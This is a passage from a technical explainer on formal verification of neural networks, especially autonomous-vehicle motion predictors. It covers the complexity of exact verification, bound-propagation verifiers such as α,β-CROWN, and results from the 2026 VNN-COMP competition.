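| 20 | 80 | 2,960 | 0.467 m/s | 549.1 s |
| 25 | 100 | 4,075 | 2.109 m/s | 28.2 s |
| 40 | 160 | 8,320 | 1.959 m/s | 645.9 s |
| 50 | 200 | 11,900 | 1.728 m/s | 13,351.2 s |
| 60 | 240 | 16,080 | not found | time-out |
| 60, proving only that the speed never exceeds 3 m/s | 240 | 16,080 | at most 3 m/s | 11,059.8 s |

At width 60, the first hidden layer has 84 × 60 weights and 60 biases, or 5,100 parameters. Each of the other three has 60 × 60 weights and 60 biases, or 3,660. The total is 5,100 + 3 × 3,660 = 16,080. The network on which the search for the exact maximum ran out of time therefore has less than a fiftieth as many parameters as the smallest model in Waymo's scaling study.

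Solving time does not rise steadily with network size. The network of width 25 has 38% more parameters than the one of width 20, yet the solver finished it about 19 times faster. Between widths 40 and 50, the parameters grow by 43% and the time by a factor of about 21. Cheng and colleagues do not explain this unevenness. A plausible reason is that training left the width-20 network with more unstable neurons or looser relaxed limits. They report only one network per width, so readers cannot separate the effect of width from chance differences between training runs. The two widest networks were still by far the slowest, so size does seem to affect solving time.

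The networks also differed in safety, although they learned from the same data. The highest suggested speed was 0.467 m/s at width 20 and 2.109 m/s at width 25. A car would take 7.5 seconds to cross a 3.5-metre-wide lane at the first speed and 1.7 seconds at the second. Cheng and colleagues were surprised that not all of their networks could guarantee the property. All five maxima they found are below 3 m/s, so they presumably had a stricter threshold in mind. With a threshold of 1 m/s, for example, the two smallest networks pass and the next three fail. Clean training data evidently did not ensure safe behaviour, and a proof about one trained network does not apply to another of slightly different width.

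At width 60 the solver could not find the exact maximum, but in just over three hours it proved that the speed never exceeds 3 m/s. As the toy predictor shows, proving a limit is easier because the solver can drop a case as soon as its upper limit falls below the threshold. To find the maximum, it has to keep splitting cases until the upper limit matches the highest value found for an actual input. Engineers who know what speed is acceptable should therefore try to prove that limit instead of finding the maximum. A search that times out can still be useful, because branch and bound has a valid upper limit at every stage.

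The theorem excludes only violent swerves, since a car moving sideways at 3 m/s crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 1.2 seconds. A predictor can satisfy the property and still give substantial probability to a dangerous move, because the property limits only the mean. If the predictor gives a probability of 0.75 to staying in lane and 0.25 to moving left at 6 m/s, the mean is 1.5 m/s and the property holds. The study also does not report how accurately each network predicts, which matters because a network that always predicts driving straight on would satisfy the property.

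### Exact verification since 2017

The times in the table reflect the methods of 2017 as well as the difficulty of the problem. The study used the encoding from *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017), which has a single constant M for each neuron instead of separate limits l and u. Interval arithmetic kept M fairly small, and the solver ran branch and bound on several processor cores. These and other improvements made verification about a hundred times faster than with a plain encoding. Tjeng and colleagues expect their verifier, which uses separate limits, to be faster by several more orders of magnitude. If that holds for predictors, their verifier might well have finished the search at width 60.

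Tjeng and colleagues also verified an image classifier with 107,496 hidden neurons, almost 450 times as many as the widest highway predictor. Their solver reached its 20-minute limit on 0.31% of images. However, they allowed only small changes to each image, and that set of inputs is much easier to verify than every highway situation with a vehicle on the left.

Specialised verifiers have since outperformed general-purpose solvers. In *FocusBranch* (2026), a pure mixed-integer program verified none of the convolutional image networks, while the paper's own branch-and-bound method verified some of them and was faster on the simpler, fully connected networks.

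Even so, six searches of the preprint server arXiv for work from 2025 and 2026 found no exact verification of a larger motion predictor. The searches relied on excerpts and did not cover work outside arXiv, such as industrial reports and paywalled journals, so one may still exist.

The searches mostly found other kinds of guarantee, or proofs about other parts of the car. Zhang and colleagues compute certificates for pedestrian predictors, but not by exact verification. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a highway car with a neural controller. They proved that collisions never happen, however long the trip, in a model with a single lane and cars ahead or behind. They also found numerous counterexamples, which they regard as signs of problems in the simulation environment that came with the task. *Formal Safety Verification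 and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls direct verification of planners with millions of neurons intractable. It instead proposes verifying a small controller that keeps the car close to the planned path.

Exact tools can fail on driving networks because of the operations a network uses, as well as its size. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 234,136 parameters to find the centre of a Lego road in camera images, and tried to prove its local robustness. Two of the verifiers, Reluplex and BaB, stopped in less than 0.4 seconds because they did not support some of the network's operations. Bukhari and colleagues blame the max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, and the smooth tanh function at the output. The same tools would have failed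 on a much smaller network with those operations. A third verifier crashed, and a fourth returned "unknown" after five seconds.

Many modern predictors, including Wayformer, use attention, which multiplies together numbers computed from different parts of the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, name these products as a reason why such networks are extremely difficult to verify. If both numbers can vary, their product is not made up of linear pieces. The mixed-integer encoding uses a finite set of linear constraints and on-off switches, so it cannot represent an attention layer exactly, even in a network with only a hundred parameters.

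## What makes the cost of exact verification grow

Solvers have improved since the search on the 240-neuron highway predictor timed out in 2017, but their improvement may have a limit. Complexity theorists try to prove how fast the running time of any possible method must grow with the size of the network. For exact verification, running time grows with the number of neurons, layers and inputs. The number of parameters matters mostly because adding parameters tends to add neurons.

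### A logic puzzle inside a network

The basic proof starts from 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle. It has yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, each of which offers three conditions and requires at least one of them to hold. For example:

(A or B or not C), (not A or C or D), (not B or not C or not D).

Answering yes to A and C and no to B and D satisfies all three clauses. Checking an answer is easy, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible answers, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every puzzle, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution fast. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and 3-SAT is NP-hard.

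Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a recipe for building any such puzzle into a ReLU network with two hidden layers. Each variable becomes an input z, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. Two ReLUs are enough to limit a number to the range from 0 to 1:

clamp(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1).

For each variable, the first hidden layer computes clamp(2z − 1), which is 1 when the variable is yes, and clamp(1 − 2z), which is 1 when it is no. For each clause, the second hidden layer adds the three signals that could satisfy it and clamps the sum, giving 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. The output is the number of satisfied clauses.

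A verifier also has to consider inputs such as 0.7, which are neither yes nor no. Wurm proves that such an input never scores higher than the yes-or-no answer it rounds to. For the puzzle above, the property "the output never exceeds 2.5" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The property fails here because the input (1, 0, 1, 0) gives an output of 3. An exact verifier that was fast on every network could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, so exact verification is NP-hard. Even small networks can encode these puzzles, and one with 50 variables and 200 clauses takes 601 neurons.

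Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is hard in the worst case even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output number. This holds however small the input set is, as long as it has some room in every direction, because the hard cases can be scaled down to fit inside it.

These results assume that some problems in NP have no fast method. This conjecture, written P ≠ NP, is one that nobody is known to have proved. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of an algebraic version, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that theorists had considered VP ≠ VNP a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Five days after the proofs were released, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math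 secrets too dangerous*, still treated P ≠ NP as open.

### Counting linear regions

Counting a network's linear regions gives a figure for the work of verifying that network, which NP-hardness does not. A linear region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern of on and off neurons. Within a region the network is a linear function, so a linear program can determine whether the property holds there. An exact method can therefore check the regions one by one.

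With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines divide the plane into regions. Three lines make at most 7 regions, and 60 lines make at most 1 + 60 + (60 × 59)/2 = 1,831. Sixty neurons have 2⁶⁰ on-off patterns, about a billion billion, but most of them never occur. With d inputs, n neurons in one layer make at most about n^d regions.

More layers multiply this number. Inside a region of the first layer, every neuron in the second layer is again a linear function of the input, so the second layer cuts that region into at most about n^d pieces, and the third layer cuts each of those. Let ℓ be the number of layers, counting the output layer, so that there are ℓ − 1 hidden layers with up to n neurons each. The number of regions is then at most about

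n^((ℓ−1)d).

Froese and colleagues' paper on parameterized hardness (ICLR 2026, extended in September 2026) describes an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer in just this way.

For a network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 60 neurons, the bound is 60⁸ regions, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁴. A computer that checked a million regions per second would finish in about five years, and a thousand such computers would take two days. With 84 inputs, as in the highway predictor, the formula gives 60³³⁶, a number with 598 digits. That is far too high, because 240 neurons have only 2²⁴⁰ on-off patterns, about 1.8 × 10⁷². The number of patterns is the tighter limit, but checking them all at a million per second would take more than 10⁵⁸ years. Branch and bound can still succeed on such networks when it can discard huge groups of patterns at once.

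### Why a cleverer method would not help in the worst case

Froese and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption, that no exact method can have a running time like 2^d × n instead of n^d. With five inputs, doubling the number of neurons would double the running time of such a method, instead of multiplying it by 32. Verification would then be practical for any network with few inputs, however wide.

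Their proof uses a different puzzle: choose one person from each of k groups so that all k know each other. The network has one input per group. Each person gets a number, chosen so that no two pairs of people have the same sum (1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 would work for five people). The output gains up to 1 for each input that matches the number of someone in its group, and up to 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum matches that of two people who know each other. With three groups, the maximum is 3 + 3 = 6 if the puzzle has a solution and at most 5 if it has none. Thousands of people would make the network wide, but it would still have only k inputs. A method that was fast on wide networks with few inputs would therefore solve this puzzle faster than is thought possible.

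"Too quickly" refers to the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Trying every possible answer to a 3-SAT puzzle with n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, no method can make the exponent grow more slowly than in proportion to n, so a running time of 2^√n, for example, would be impossible. The hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and neither has been proved.

If the hypothesis is true, then for any fixed number of layers, the exponent in the running time of verification must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so listing all the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. Depth also makes verification harder. Froese and colleagues show that verification is NP-hard even for networks that take a single number as input, if they can have any number of layers. In their construction, the early layers extract the digits of that number one at a time,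 and the digits serve as the answers to a puzzle.

It is still open whether a method could reduce the exponent by a constant factor, for example from d to d/2. With two inputs, halving the exponent would turn 60⁸ into 60⁴, or about 13 million regions, which a computer could check in seconds. Even guaranteeing an answer within any fixed factor of the true maximum is NP-hard.

### Where the parameter count enters

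The table below uses the same formulas to compare networks that differ in one respect at a time. The parameter counts exclude the output layer, and the ceiling is the smaller of n^((ℓ−1)d) and the number of on-off patterns.

| Hidden layers | Inputs | Neurons | Parameters | Ceiling on regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 3,720 | 2 | 3,720 | 11,160 | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| 4 layers of 60 | 2 | 240 | 11,160 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
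| 4 layers of 600 | 2 | 2,400 | 1,083,600 | 1.7 × 10²² |
| 4 layers of 60 | 84 | 240 | 16,080 | 1.8 × 10⁷² |

Two of these networks have 11,160 parameters each, but the ceiling for the deep one is 12 million times higher. Widening the deep network from 60 to 600 neurons per layer multiplies its parameters by 97 and its ceiling by 10⁸. Keeping the width at 60 and raising the number of inputs from 2 to 84 adds only 44% to the parameters but multiplies the ceiling by about 10⁵⁸. The parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. The ceilings are not running times, so a verifier may well finish a network from the bottom row before one from the top.

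More parameters take up more memory and make the linear program for each region slower to set up and solve. The time per region grows as a fixed power of the network's size, much more slowly than the number of regions. Parameters have a larger indirect effect, because developers usually add them by adding neurons, which can increase the number of regions.

The number of parameters also doesn't determine the number of on-off choices. A layer without ReLUs adds parameters but no on-off choices. Many predictors apply the same small network to each road user, so going from five road users to fifty multiplies the neurons and inputs by ten without adding parameters. Removing weights but keeping the neurons doesn't avoid the worst case either, because Froese and colleagues' worst-case networks with one hidden layer have only a few non-zero weights per neuron.

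### Unstable neurons and the input set

An exact method only has to split unstable neurons, the ones that switch within the input set. If only 20 of the highway predictor's 240 neurons were unstable, they would have at most 2²⁰ patterns, about a million. For a trained network, the number of unstable neurons is therefore a much better guide to the computation required than the total number of neurons.

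The cost of exact verification depends heavily on the input set. The toy predictor from the hand proof has two neurons that are unstable when speed and distance can each be anything from 0 to 1. If speed is between 0.8 and 1 and distance is between 0.3 and 0.5, both neurons are always on. The output is then always 2x₁ − 1, and one linear program finishes the proof without splitting.

Splitting a large input set into small ones that are easy to verify works if there are few inputs, but the number of small sets grows exponentially with the number of inputs split. Halving the range of every input produces 4 sets for two inputs, 32 for five, and 2⁸⁰, more than a million billion billion, for the 80 inputs of a pedestrian and four neighbours. Splitting only the inputs that matter most helps if there are few of them.

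The property can also use fewer dimensions than the network has inputs. Suppose it concerns only cars that approach the junction along a straight lane at constant speed. All eight recorded positions are then linear functions of two numbers, the starting point and the speed, so d is 2 even though the network takes 16 inputs. However, the proof does not cover cars that change speed or drift sideways, even slightly.

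Depth also makes exact verification harder in practice. Interval arithmetic treats the neurons in a layer as if they could all reach their extremes at once, and the resulting error builds up from layer to layer. Many neurons in later layers therefore appear unstable even though they never switch, and the verifier may still have to split them.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

An NP-hardness proof shows that some networks are hard to verify. The networks in these proofs are built to encode problems such as 3-SAT, which motion predictors are not trained to solve. Trained networks might have far fewer regions than the bounds allow, or regions that a verifier can easily discard in groups. Froese and colleagues write that it is unclear which assumptions of this kind would be natural, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

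One reason for optimism came from the simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programs. It is very slow on specially constructed examples but fast in practice, and small random changes to the numbers in those examples make them easy to solve. If small random changes also made hard networks easy to verify, verification might be fast for any network whose weights contain some randomness, as trained weights do.

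*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, July 2026) shows that hard networks can stay hard to verify exactly after small random changes to their weights and biases. An adversary picks a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1, and each weight and bias then receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Soltanalian proved that no exact verifier can have a fast average running time on the noisy versions of every such network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP fast. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three incoming weights per neuron.

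The proof relies on 3-SAT puzzles in which either all of the clauses can be satisfied or at most 90% of them can. Telling the two kinds apart is still NP-hard. Each satisfied clause adds a third to the output of Soltanalian's network, so with 600 clauses the maximum is either 200 or at most 180. If the property sets a limit of 190, the noise has to shift the output by at least 10 to change the answer. Both the gap and the combined effect of the noise grow with the number of clauses, but at this noise level the gap remains larger. For m clauses, the chance that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which for 600 clauses is about 3 × 10⁻³³.

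The result still concerns the worst starting network, and the noise is small. Soltanalian points out that it does not predict running times for trained networks, and that fast methods may exist for networks with a fixed number of inputs, few unstable neurons, a special architecture or wide safety margins produced by training. But if trained predictors turn out to be easy to verify, irregular weights alone will not explain why, and a developer who wants a network that is easy to verify has to aim for one of those other features.

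Uncertainty about the weights makes verification harder than random noise does. A memory fault in a car's computer, for example, can change a weight after verification. Wurm proves that if every weight can lie anywhere in a small range, verification becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in the real numbers. This is true even for networks without ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed, because each neuron now multiplies two unknowns, a weight and a signal.

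### Transformers

Many recent predictors are transformers, which are networks built around attention. Some theoretical results about transformers seem much worse than NP-hardness, but they apply to a motion predictor only if it meets their conditions.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that it is undecidable whether a transformer answers "yes" to at least one input. This means that no program can answer the question correctly for every transformer, however long it runs. The proof needs inputs of unlimited length, attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring items, a sufficiently rich encoding of each item's position, and a small ReLU network that helps compute the scores. The problem remains undecidable even if the precision of the arithmetic grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

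Limiting the input length makes the question decidable. For inputs of at most n items, it is NP-complete if we measure the running time against n itself. If we measure it against the number of digits in n, the question is complete for NEXPTIME, a class of problems whose solutions can take exponentially long even to check. Using a fixed number of bits for every value also makes the question decidable, for inputs of any length, but it is then at least as hard as anything in NEXPTIME.

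In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) consider transformers in which each item attends to exactly one other item, again with inputs of any length. Under standard assumptions, deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^N) for a transformer of size N. A small transformer of this kind can count to an enormous number, so the shortest input it accepts may be too long to write down.

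Developers limit the length of a motion predictor's input by fixing the number of past positions and setting a maximum for the road users and map segments it takes in. The undecidability proof and the doubly exponential bound therefore do not apply. The NP-completeness result comes closer to applying, but Sälzer and colleagues treat inputs as strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, whereas a predictor takes in coordinates.

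When coordinates can be any real number, exact verification may not be decidable for networks that use softmax. Most transformers use this function to turn scores into attention weights. Softmax uses the exponential function, and with only two scores it is the same as the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that some older networks use instead of ReLU. Nobody knows whether exact verification is decidable for a family of networks with sigmoid and similar functions. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that this question is equivalent to a problem about the exponential function that the logician Alfred Tarski posed and that has been open since the 1950s. On a real computer, exact verification is decidable in principle because the inputs have finitely many possible values, but 80 inputs of 32 bits each have 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible values,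 far too many to try.

Allowing a small error greatly changes the theoretical difficulty of verification. Isac and colleagues note that finding the largest output of a sigmoid network is NP-complete if the answer may be off by a stated amount, which puts the problem back in the same class as verifying ReLU networks. The error matters very little in driving, because an engineer who needs a limit of 2 metres can prove one of 1.99 metres and leave a centimetre for the error.

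## How approximate verifiers work and what they achieve on large networks

Verifiers for large networks also allow some error, but do not fix its size in advance. They first compute bounds that are guaranteed to hold but may be too loose to prove the property. Many then split the problem into smaller cases and compute new bounds for each.

### Intervals, lines and zonotopes

A very small network shows how these methods differ. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two identical neurons, and it subtracts one neuron's output from the other's:

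y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The output is always 0, but a program has to establish this from the weights. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron's output between 0 and 1, and therefore bounds the difference between −1 and 1. These bounds are correct but loose, since they allow one neuron to output 1 while the other outputs 0, which cannot happen because both have the same input.

Linear bounds avoid part of this error by keeping track of x. Each neuron gets two straight lines, one that is never above the ReLU and one that is never below it. If the number a going into an unstable neuron lies between l and u, the lines are

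αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l),

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Here l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (x + 1)/2. With α = 0.5, putting the first neuron on its upper line and the second on its lower line gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 0.5x = 0.5.

Swapping the lines gives y ≥ −0.5, so the range is half as wide as before.

CROWN (2018) does the same in deep networks. It works backwards from the output one layer at a time, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of its weight. When it reaches the inputs, the limit is a linear function of them, and its largest value is easy to find by setting each input to one end of its range. CROWN finds l and u for a hidden neuron in the same way, treating that neuron as the output. Carrying guaranteed limits through a network is called bound propagation.

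Zonotopes are another way to keep track of the input. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, define a zonotope as all the points reachable from a centre by moving along fixed directions, each by some amount ε between −1 and 1. In the example, x is simply ε₁. A neuron that is always on passes this expression along unchanged, and one that is always off outputs 0. An unstable neuron needs a new error term to cover the gap between its two lines:

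z₁ = 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂  and  z₂ = 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₃.

The difference is 0.25ε₂ − 0.25ε₃, which again lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The part that depends on x cancels, but the error terms do not, because the method treats them as independent.

Only unstable neurons add error, however many parameters the network has. The size of each error depends on the range of the neuron's input. If x varied only between −0.1 and 0.1, the limits on y would be −0.05 and 0.05. A small input set therefore reduces both the number of unstable neurons and the error each one adds.

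### Choosing the slopes

The slope of 0.5 was a good choice. For other slopes, the upper limit is

y ≤ 0.5 + (0.5 − α)x,

and its largest value over all x is 0.5 + |0.5 − α|. With α at 0 or 1 this comes to 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic.

Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so a verifier can search for the best slope and stop at any time without losing soundness. α-CROWN searches by gradient ascent, a step-by-step adjustment much like the one used to train a network. In a deep network, it adjusts the slopes of many neurons together and improves the limits on the hidden layers as well as the output.

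### Branch and bound on a graphics processor

The verifier can remove the remaining error by splitting the example into two cases at x = 0. When x is positive, both neurons are on and y = x − x = 0. When x is negative, both are off and y = 0 − 0 = 0.

Splitting works much less well with interval arithmetic alone. When x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic computes y as the difference of two numbers that each lie between 0 and 1, so its range for y is still −1 to 1. Proving that y stays within 0.01 of zero would require splitting the interval from 0 to 1 into 100 pieces.

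α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It can split the range of an input, as above, or split a neuron into on and off, as a mixed-integer solver does. Splitting neurons is the better choice when a network has thousands of inputs, but it creates a difficulty. The case "first neuron on" comes with the extra fact that x ≥ 0, whereas ordinary bound propagation only uses the original range of x. In this case z₁ = x, and the upper line of the second neuron gives

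y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = 0.5x − 0.5.

At x = −1 the right-hand side is −1, even though x = −1 does not belong to this case. β-CROWN, the part of the verifier that handles such facts, subtracts βx for some β of zero or more. Since x ≥ 0 here, this can only lower the right-hand side, so the limit stays valid:

y ≥ 0.5x − 0.5 − βx.

With β = 0.5 the right-hand side is −0.5 for every x, which is a better limit than −1. The verifier searches for good values of β just as it does for α. Splitting the second neuron as well gives exactly 0.

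Even the second split is unnecessary if the verifier can deduce that x ≥ 0 turns the second neuron on too. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added a technique for this called Clip-and-Verify, which uses the constraints from each split to discard inputs and tighten the limits on hidden neurons. According to the team's entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it can more than halve the time needed to verify that a neural controller keeps a system stable.

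These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly and for many cases at once. A mixed-integer solver usually solves a linear program for each case, which gives tighter bounds but takes much longer. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

With enough splitting, this method is complete for ReLU networks, so an approximate verifier differs from an exact one mostly in how long it runs.

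### A limit on bounding neurons separately

Before splitting, no choice of slopes could bring the limit in the example under 0.5, and neither could using several lower lines at once. At x = 0, the values z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0 satisfy every line that is valid for a single neuron, so y = 0.5 remains possible.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that this problem also affects real networks. The paper brings all earlier verifiers based on linear programs into one framework and computes the best result that any method in the framework could give. In every case tested, even that result was too loose to measure the network's robustness accurately, so choosing better lines for each neuron could not have fixed the problem.

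*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier by including the weighted sum that goes into the ReLU. The toy predictor from the proof by hand shows how much this can help. Its two relevant neurons were ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the linear program gave an upper limit of 1.5 on their sum. But x₁ is at most 1, so the first neuron never outputs more than x₂, and the second never outputs more than 1 − x₂. Therefore

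y ≤ x₂ + (1 − x₂) = 1,

which is the exact maximum. It proves the limit of 1.2 metres without any of the three cases that the earlier proof needed.

For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the improvement does nothing, because each neuron has only one input. A verifier has to consider the two neurons together, which it can do with cutting planes, extra inequalities that link several neurons. For example, the inequality z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0 would give the exact upper limit of 0. α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, and derives some of them from its own branch and bound.

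### Training a network to be easier to certify

Networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The output of

y = w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x)

is 0 whatever the weight w is, but interval arithmetic gives limits of −w and w. Ordinary training would leave w alone because it has no effect on the prediction error. Certified training adds the verifier's limits to the quantity that training minimises, so w shrinks towards zero and even interval arithmetic can verify the result. The 2019 paper on the convex relaxation barrier mentions a striking case of this. Interval limits are usually very loose, yet carefully tuned training with them produced networks whose verified accuracy was among the best at the time.

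Engineers can also modify a network after training to make it easier to verify, as *VNN* (2023) does. For a handwritten-digit classifier with two layers of 50 neurons, this raised the share of images a verifier could certify from 22.5% to 75.5% in one setting and from 1% to 32% in another.

The reverse is possible as well. Suppose the number a going into a neuron is always between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always on and outputs a. The expression

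2 + ReLU(a − 2) − ReLU(2 − a)

also equals a, but both of its neurons are unstable. A tool called ReluSplitter makes networks harder to verify by making stable neurons unstable without changing what the network computes. The 2026 competition included 120 instances based on it. α,β-CROWN settled all of them, while Bright, a newer verifier that uses similar techniques, settled 68%.

### The 2026 competition

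VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, is the best available evidence of what these methods achieve, because the organisers run every tool themselves. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 rules, under which each test, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours, so 100 instances could have 3.6 minutes each. Tools earn no extra points for finishing early.

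Each team chooses one of three types of cloud machine that cost the same to rent. Ten of the 13 tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors and one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. An engineering team could easily rent the same hardware and run it for much longer.

The regular track had 3,373 instances from 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark of text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN settled all of those, which raises its overall percentage slightly. It settled 91% of the rest. However, the designers of some benchmarks had removed the instances that CROWN could easily prove, which made the remaining ones harder than a typical sample.

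SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples, almost as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers that excluded easy instances, it proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so the difference is partly due to hardware.

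Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It settled 3,108 instances with no wrong answers, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which builds on research going back to 2018. Bak's group also entered its older verifier, nnenum, which settled 1,378 instances, but it entered about half as many benchmarks and did not use a graphics processor.

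Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, including zonotopes, slope optimisation and mixed-integer programming. Its success suggests that building a verifier takes far less work than it used to. This could matter for motion predictors, because some verifiers stop when a network contains an operation they do not support, as happened with the network for the Lego road. A team with an unusual predictor might now be able to add the missing operations itself.

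The competition also included networks of the kind that make verification NP-hard. One benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT problems, each with up to 100 variables, as ReLU networks. Four tools settled all 100, and α,β-CROWN usually took about a second or less. A network that encodes an NP-hard problem can therefore still be quick to verify at a moderate size. This is consistent with the theory, since random problems of this size are also easy for ordinary 3-SAT solvers.

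### Parameters, inputs and results

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks from the regular track. The networks differ greatly in size, so the results can be used to test whether a large number of parameters rules out verification.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled | Proofs among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (large image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 |
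| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 8 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 127 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| LSNC (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 68 |

The CIFAR-100 classifiers have the lowest share, though they have far fewer parameters than VGG16 or the largest lattice networks. Time limits differ between benchmarks, so the shares are only a rough measure of difficulty, but they do not fall as the number of parameters rises.

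The smallest networks in the table were among the hardest for most tools. LSNC has 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. The inputs in this benchmark range over ring-shaped regions of the controller's state space instead of staying close to one recorded input. The tools also had less than half a minute per instance on average.

Results on ACAS Xu show how much the methods have improved. Its networks have only 300 neurons each, but when researchers first tried to verify them, some properties took days to check and other checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a time limit of under two minutes per instance, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

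The lattice networks are larger but have only two inputs. The parameter counts in this benchmark differ by a factor of almost 4,000, while α,β-CROWN's reported proof times range from about one second to less than eight. The largest count is somewhat misleading because the designers built these networks by stacking several separate paths into one fully connected network, which leaves many weights at zero.

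The image generators have few inputs because the thousands of pixels are computed inside the network being verified. Each generator is trained to draw a car at a given distance ahead, and its only inputs are that distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to check that the estimate stays close to the distance requested. Another benchmark puts an image generator in front of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, which reduces the inputs to four. Nine tools settled all 60 of its instances. Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can draw, so the real camera could still produce one that breaks the property.

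### VGG16

VGG16 has the most parameters of any network in the competition. Its input is 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels. All 18 properties concern this same network, so the number of parameters cannot explain any differences in how hard they are to verify.

α,β-CROWN proved the first 15 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each, and the last three in 1,051 to 1,103 seconds. The slowest proof took about 120 times as long as the fastest. PyRAT and NeuralSAT, which came third and fourth overall, also proved the first 15 but none of the last three. Vibecheck managed one of the three, in 1,059 seconds. With 18 instances sharing six hours, the average limit was 20 minutes, so even the winner did not have much time to spare.

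Some of the properties let only one pixel change, so at most three input values vary, while others let all 150,528 values vary. Ladner and colleagues do not list how many values each property lets vary, so their results do not confirm that larger input sets, the obvious explanation, made the three proofs slow.

Researchers have been verifying some properties of VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, since at least 2020. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) reported proving the robustness of VGG16, and of the slightly deeper VGG19, for small input sets. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included VGG16 properties in which more than 95,000 values could change. Properties in which all the values could change were left out only because the program that read the property files could not handle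 them.

### Where verifiers still run out of time

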